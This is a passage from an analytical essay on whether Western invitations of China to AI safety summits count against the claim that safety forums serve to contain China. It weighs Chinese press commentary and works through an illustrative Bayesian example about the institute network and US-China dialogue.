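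Officials have continued to voice concern about AI and suspicion of Western restrictions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reported that, days before Britain and China began a formal dialogue on AI, Ambassador Zheng called for international cooperation and risk testing. He also warned that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security". This was blunter than his article after Bletchley, though he was complaining about obstacles to scientific and technological cooperation, not the summit.

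At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi called for better measures "to forestall loss of control" and a "consensus-based global governance framework", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). "Consensus-based" probably means that a small group should not set the rules on its own. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so it is useful evidence that such statements exist, but not of how they compare in number or weight with more suspicious ones.

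### Does anyone in China call it a tactical exception?

These Chinese officials, journalists and academics differ considerably in what they say about the hosts' motives, but none calls the invitation a tactical exception. The usual Chinese phrase for a temporary expedient, *quanyi zhi ji* (权宜之计), does not appear in the Chinese-language articles on Bletchley or in Gao's brief.

| Speaker or text | Date | Standing | Motive attributed to the hosts |
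|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily editorial | September 2023 | State newspaper | Giving in to Washington and to British hawks |
| Cui Hongjian, in Chen and Zhao | September 2023 | University professor | Restoring Britain's standing after Brexit |
| Global Times editorial | November 2023 | Party-owned newspaper | "Subjective calculations", not explained |
| Shen Yi, in Zhao | November 2023 | University researcher | Raising Britain's status |
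| Unnamed analysts, in Global Times | November 2023 | Unknown | Enticing China in some areas while cracking down in others |
| Qin An, in Global Times | November 2023 | Expert at a police law society | Forming a "small circle" against China |
| Zheng | November 2023 | Serving ambassador | None |
| Gao | November 2024 | Author at a university centre | Keeping Western dominance; invitation not mentioned |
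| Fu Ying | February 2025 | Former vice foreign minister | None |

To call the invitations a tactical exception is to claim that they served a short-term purpose and that the policy of exclusion had not changed. Nobody in the table makes both claims. Cui and Shen come close to the first, since they thought Britain wanted the summit for its own prestige. But neither said this was why Britain had invited China, and Britain could have wanted both prestige and China's cooperation. Qin described a policy of exclusion, but was talking about the sessions China could not join.

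The analysts come closest to treating China's inclusion as a tactical exception, because "entice" suggests that the friendly gesture was insincere. But they describe a lasting habit of cooperating with China where that is useful and obstructing it elsewhere, which is nearer to layered inclusion. Their view is also a single sentence, from people the newspaper did not name, in an article that mostly celebrated the declaration.

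"Tactical exception" is therefore an outsider's summary. It is a reasonable guess at how a suspicious Chinese official might explain Bletchley, and parts of it appear in the Chinese press, but it is not a known Chinese position. Chinese authors did openly state the layered version, though not under that name, in September 2023, during the summit, and again in 2024.

### What state newspapers can and cannot show

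Chinese state newspapers are good evidence of what the authorities let people say about the summit at a given time, but much weaker evidence of what officials believed. An editorial may follow an instruction or an editor's guess about what superiors want, and English-language editorials may be attempts to influence foreigners. China Daily's September editorial, which demanded full participation while Britain was still deciding, could have been a sincere complaint, an attempt to get better terms, or both.

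The lack of a published tactical-exception argument is even harder to interpret, because it does not show that nobody in Beijing believed one. After Bletchley, China's science ministry insisted that Wu had attended a meeting on the second day. A newspaper that protested about China's exclusion that day would have embarrassed the ministry and spoiled a diplomatic success. An official who privately thought the invitation was a trick would also have had little reason to say so while China was gaining standing from it.

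Still, the absence of claims in the Chinese press that the invitation was a ruse is some evidence of how officials wanted it to be seen. Editors were willing to print that Washington was using the summit to impose its rules and that the allies were forming a circle against China, so suspicion was clearly allowed. If officials had wanted to promote the idea that the invitation was a ruse, the newspapers could easily have carried it. Officials preferred to present it as a tribute to China's importance, which flattered their own government and made attending look like a decision taken from strength.

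The named experts are a little more informative, because they disagreed. Zeng thought the summit was worthwhile but too small, Li Zonghui saw it as the start of global AI governance, and Qin thought there was an American strategy behind the second day. All three appeared in Global Times within ten days, so there was apparently no single approved explanation of what Britain had done. But journalists chose whom to quote, and none of the three is known to have taken part in Beijing's decision to attend.

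## How far the invitations weaken the containment reading

Chinese commentators mostly took the invitation to Bletchley as proof of China's importance, though a few saw an American plan in the summit's second day. An event supports an explanation only if it was more likely under that explanation than under the others. By this standard, the invitations almost rule out the strong version of the containment reading, in which the West wants to shut China out altogether. They barely weaken the layered version, in which China joins the general discussion while others do the practical work without it.

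### When an event counts against a hypothesis

The invitations to China count against the containment reading only if that reading made them less likely than rival readings did. If a man invites his neighbours to dinner, they can largely rule out that he wants to avoid them, but not that he wants to sell them insurance, because people selling insurance also invite their neighbours to dinner.

The Bayes factor is the usual measure of how strongly an event favours one hypothesis over another, as Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* explains. It is the chance of the event if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its chance if the second is true. A factor of 2 means the event is twice as likely under the first hypothesis, while a factor of 1 means it favours neither, however surprising it was.

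Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability. To get the new probability of a hypothesis, take its old probability, multiply by the chance of the event if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the overall chance of the event. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the event:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The overall chance of the event, P(E), is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the competing hypotheses. Statisticians call P(E | H) the "likelihood", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* considers unfortunate. The likelihood is how well the hypothesis predicts the event, but people easily mistake it for how probable the hypothesis is. Someone who argues that a scheming host would send just such an invitation is making a claim about the likelihood, which doesn't yet establish whether the host is scheming.

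The same encyclopedia's article *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. We therefore have to state the alternatives before we can say what the invitation proves.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates by any of the people involved. The example also treats "the West" as a single actor, which it is not. It has three hypotheses: strong containment, layered containment, and no containment. Under no containment, Western governments may protect their secrets but do not use AI safety to slow or exclude China.

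Suppose an observer starts with probabilities of 0.2 for strong containment, 0.4 for layered containment and 0.4 for no containment. A host determined to exclude China would hardly ever invite it, so the chance of an invitation under strong containment is 0.05. Under layered containment it is 0.6, because the host wants China in the general discussion but might not bother to invite it. With no containment it is 0.8, since even a well-disposed host might worry that inviting China would draw criticism at home or make the meeting less productive.

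Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.01, 0.24 and 0.32, which add up to 0.57. Dividing each product by 0.57 gives the new probabilities. The observer then learns that the testing agreement and the institute network left China out, and repeats the calculation. The chance of excluding China is 0.9 for both containing hosts and 0.4 for a host that does not aim to contain it.

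| | Strong | Layered | None | Containment of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of an invitation | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| After the invitation | 1.8% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Chance of exclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| After the exclusion | 2.5% | 61.2% | 36.3% | 63.7% |
| After the exclusion, if an ordinary host's chance is 0.8 | 1.9% | 44.9% | 53.2% | 46.8% |

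The invitation lowers the probability of the containment reading from 60% to about 44%, but nearly all of that fall comes from the strong version. The layered version becomes slightly more likely, because the invitation counts so heavily against the strong one. The exclusion then raises the probability of containment to about 64%, a little above where it started.

The last row changes only the chance that an ordinary security-minded government, with no wish to hold China back, would still have kept it out of testing. At 0.8, the exclusion is nearly as likely without containment as with it, so it is only weak evidence of containment, and the probability of containment ends at about 47%. The invitation and the exclusion cancel out when this chance is about 0.47.

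The result depends mostly on this assumption, which is hard to estimate. As a crude guide, 18 of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration were missing from the testing agreement, which suggests a chance of about 0.64 and leaves the probability of containment at about 52%. But China was not a typical member of the 28, because it was both a developer of frontier AI and a rival of the United States.

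The result also depends on how likely an invitation is under the layered version. With an ordinary host's chance of exclusion back at 0.4, lowering the layered version's chance of an invitation from 0.6 to 0.3 leaves containment at 48%, and raising it to 0.8 leaves containment at 70%. The starting probabilities affect the final figure but not whether it rises or falls. An observer who began with containment at 30%, split between the two versions in the same proportion, would end at about 33% or 20%, depending on how readily an ordinary host excludes a rival.

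The example counts China's exclusion from the testing agreement and from the network as one event, because much the same governments made both decisions, probably for the same reasons. Counting them as two independent events, each with the same chances, would wrongly raise the probability of the containment reading to about 80%.

Anyone who thinks the invitation was a tactical exception should put the chance of an invitation under the strong version above 5%. If that chance were 25%, the probability of the strong version would fall to about 8% instead of under 2%. But this calculation covers only one invitation, and China has now attended four summits.

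### The invitation as a refutation

Sunak gave the best support to the argument that the invitation refutes containment, although he was answering British critics, not Chinese ones. Henshall reported that after the summit Sunak told Elon Musk that anyone who wanted a serious conversation needed to invite China. Saying so had also hurt him politically. A host who believes this is not trying to shut China out, so his example leaves almost nothing of the strong version of the containment reading.

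The argument that Britain invited China to have a serious conversation fails against the layered version of the containment reading, because a host who meant to keep China out of the work would also want that conversation. Refuting this version would take evidence that Britain wanted China involved in the work as well as the discussions, and the second day at Bletchley suggests it did not.

Some of what might look like containment was ordinary competition, which also occurred between allies. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* pointed out that Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American safety institute in her opening remarks at Britain's own summit. Halfway through the summit, two technology companies announced supercomputers funded by the British government, and Donelan, the technology secretary, talked of cementing Britain's place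 as a world leader in AI safety. Governments that compete like this with their allies will probably compete with China too, so their desire to lead is poor evidence that they want to contain China.

### Drexel on chips and Trager on nuclear weapons

Bill Drexel, the think-tank analyst, thought the chip controls mattered far more than the summit. He told Henshall that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together on AI at Bletchley was missing the larger picture. The signatories gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the summit's declaration, whereas the controls reduced American companies' sales, and a policy that requires a sacrifice is usually better evidence of what a government wants.

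Drexel was right about American policy. By 2026 American rule-makers were writing of the need to maintain technological superiority, which is enough to show that the United States wants to stay ahead. The containment reading covers controls as well as forums and claims only that they serve "wholly or partly" to slow China, so the controls come close to establishing a modest version of it for the United States.

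The export controls are much weaker evidence about the summits. Washington did not need AI safety to justify the controls, so it would probably have imposed them whether or not it also saw safety forums as a way to hold China back. The Bayes factor on that narrower question is above 1, but not far above it, because a government willing to slow a rival by one means is only somewhat more likely to try another.

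Drexel thought that even narrow cooperation with China might be difficult. Robert Trager was more hopeful, concluding from his comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 that the two countries could cooperate on common interests without first repairing their relationship.

Events in 2026 support Trager's view, though they were slow to come. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the agreement on a channel for AI incidents came with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with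 US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Drexel's doubts still have some force. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also needed almost three years after Bletchley, and some alarming AI failures, to agree to even this much.

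Trager's argument often helps people defend the invitation, but it doesn't help them refute containment. If bitter rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, an invitation to discuss one doesn't show that the rivalry has softened. In the example, his argument is a reason to think an invitation fairly likely even if the layered version is true, which makes the invitation weaker evidence against that version.

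The treaty is also a precedent for a real safety measure that preserves a lead. It addressed a real danger, and it let the recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promised never to acquire any. Moderate holders of the containment reading suspect that AI safety measures also address real dangers while preserving a lead.

Trager, who was not defending containment, told Henshall that many people in the US government hoped export restrictions would be enough to govern AI, but that there were real reasons to question this. He wanted the summits to continue alongside the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

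### Security practice or China's own choice

Defenders of the hosts can attribute China's absence from the practical work to ordinary security precautions or to China's own choice, rather than to containment. Either explanation makes the absence more likely under "no containment", which moves the example towards its last row.

Security concerns explain China's absence from Sunak's testing session well, because companies with unreleased models took part. They explain its absence from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes less well, because the network publishes some of its methods. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) says its founders wanted a "new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". China's absence also fits badly with UK AISI's (2026) argument that the approach to evaluating AI must spread globally as AI does.

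Scott Singer's advice to Britain in 2024 shows that a cautious government had other choices. Although Singer wanted officials to examine technical exchanges carefully, he thought some joint work would neither strengthen China's offensive capabilities nor reveal those of Western countries. He took his examples from statements that leading Western and Chinese scientists had signed together:

- agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, with a way to convene the safety authorities of different countries
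- a framework to stop the development or use of models above certain levels of risk
- independent research on how to verify the safety tests that developers run

An ordinary host might therefore have a 0.8 chance of excluding China from the testing session but a much lower chance of excluding it from the network. However, keeping a rival out entirely is simpler than deciding at each meeting what it may hear, so officials who worry about leaks may prefer to exclude China even if they have no wish to slow its AI.

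The claim that China excluded itself best fits the ministers' statement at Seoul, which Beijing probably chose not to sign. Li and Li, who thought China was keeping its distance from Western rule-making, also mentioned a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China led and more than 140 countries supported. A government with that much support at the UN may see less reason to join a group whose rules other countries wrote.

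But some prominent Chinese scientists wanted to join. At Bletchley, Yi Zeng said every country should have something like an AI safety institute and that the institutes should then form a network, ITPro reported. Six months later, ten governments and the EU agreed to build almost exactly that, at a session without China. In July, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang called for a Chinese institute, as Elmgren and Guest noted. China later launched an association in Paris, which the Carnegie Endowment took as a sign that Beijing was willing to engage on frontier AI outside the United Nations.

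DigiChina concluded in early 2025 that it was still unclear why China was absent from the network. But a choice not to sign a text doesn't explain why China was not at Sunak's session or among the members in San Francisco, since no invitation to either has become public.

### One West or several

The example treats the West as one actor, which is its most obvious simplification. Britain invited China while the United States restricted China's access to chips, and Singer thought Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. British officials have kept talking to Chinese researchers since. In *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, Liu described a recent discussion in Shenzhen with Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, and called for the two countries to work together on AI.

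The US government has itself been divided over chip restrictions. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences he had voiced between his department and the Commerce Department.

It makes more sense to estimate the probability of containment separately for each government. An observer might reasonably start with a high probability for the United States, given the chip controls. Britain's invitation would hardly change that estimate, because Britain would probably have sent it whatever Washington's aims were. The observer might start much lower for Britain, and the invitation would count for more there because it is direct evidence of Britain's own aims.

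Defenders of the containment reading can answer that China faces the combined effect of these policies, whatever each government intends. This is a fair answer if the reading is about results. But it means dropping the claim that there was a common plan, and with it any accusation that Britain's invitation was part of one.

### Whether anything could refute the layered version

Sceptics can object that the layered version fits every possible event, because its defenders can dismiss any invitation as symbolic and count any exclusion as proof. If so, the evidence gives no reason to believe it.

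Some people do reason this way. The political scientist Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, reasoned this way about the Soviet Union. Political psychologists call this the inherent bad faith model. Someone who holds it assumes that the other country is implacably hostile and takes any friendly act as propaganda or a sign of weakness.

American arguments for dialogue sometimes lend support to the containment reading. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials said AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A suspicious official in Beijing could conclude from this that even the dialogue was a way of gathering intelligence. But a former official trying to persuade sceptical Americans to support such talks would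 say much the same even if the talks had an honest purpose.

Nevertheless, the objection is wrong about the layered version as the example states it. That version gives exclusion a chance of 0.9 and therefore admission only 0.1, so it can't confidently predict both. If Britain had brought China into the testing agreement and the network had then admitted it, containment in the example would have fallen from 44% to about 12%. Even with a host who was otherwise very likely to exclude China, it would have fallen to about 28%.

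Some proponents of the containment reading had already distinguished between an inner and an outer tier, so they did not simply invent the distinction afterwards to explain away an invitation. China Daily complained of a two-tier summit in September 2023, and a Tsinghua brief forecast a "core circle" before the network had met.

The layered version becomes irrefutable if its defenders revise its predictions after each event. If the network had admitted China, they could have claimed that the real work had been happening in a smaller group all along. That might be true, but it would be a new hypothesis, with a lower starting probability because it requires more hidden coordination.

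### What would count against it

Each observation below weakens the containment reading to the extent that it is less likely from a government that wants to keep China out of practical work than from one that does not.

| Observation | Strength against the layered version | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full membership of the institute network for a Chinese body | Strong | No public offer |
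| An associate or observer place, of the kind Adan and colleagues proposed | Moderate | No public offer, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the 2024 meetings |
| Joint tests of a frontier model by Chinese and Western state institutes | Strong | No known case; Singapore has worked with a Beijing institute on red-teaming |
| An exchange of testing practices between governments | Moderate | Washington has said it expects one; no public sign that it has happened |
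| A seat for China at a leaders' session that arranges practical work on frontier AI | Strong | Not at Bletchley or Seoul; the leaders in Paris arranged no such work |
| Chip rules that restrict only military users | Strong, for the United States | No; the 2026 licence rule also caps China's purchases relative to American ones |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Weak, because hostile rivals want one too | Agreed in September 2026; not clear whether it works yet |

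The exchange of testing practices is the most interesting entry because testing is the subject that the like-minded countries discussed without China in 2023. On 10 November 2026, Bessent said in a New York speech that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Suppose a government that doesn't want to contain China is twice as likely to do this as one that does. If the exchange actually took place, the probability of containment in the example would fall from 64% to about 47%.

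So far it is only an expectation. Ten days later, back from Shenzhen, Bessent called the agreement on human involvement in military decisions a major achievement of the trip, and AsiaOne's account of his remarks contains nothing about testing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

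The content of an exchange would also matter. If American officials only described methods that the network had already published, that would be weak evidence, because a government that wanted to keep China out of substantive work would be almost as likely to do the same. Joint tests of a model would be much better evidence against the containment reading, since each side would have to show the other how it does its testing.

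China could provide some of the missing evidence by applying to join the network, but no application has become public. If the members accepted one and gave the Chinese body the same access as Kenya's, that would seriously weaken the layered version of the containment reading. If they admitted India and rejected China, that would strengthen it, though the members might have rejected China on security grounds. If China never applies, it becomes harder to blame the members alone for its absence.
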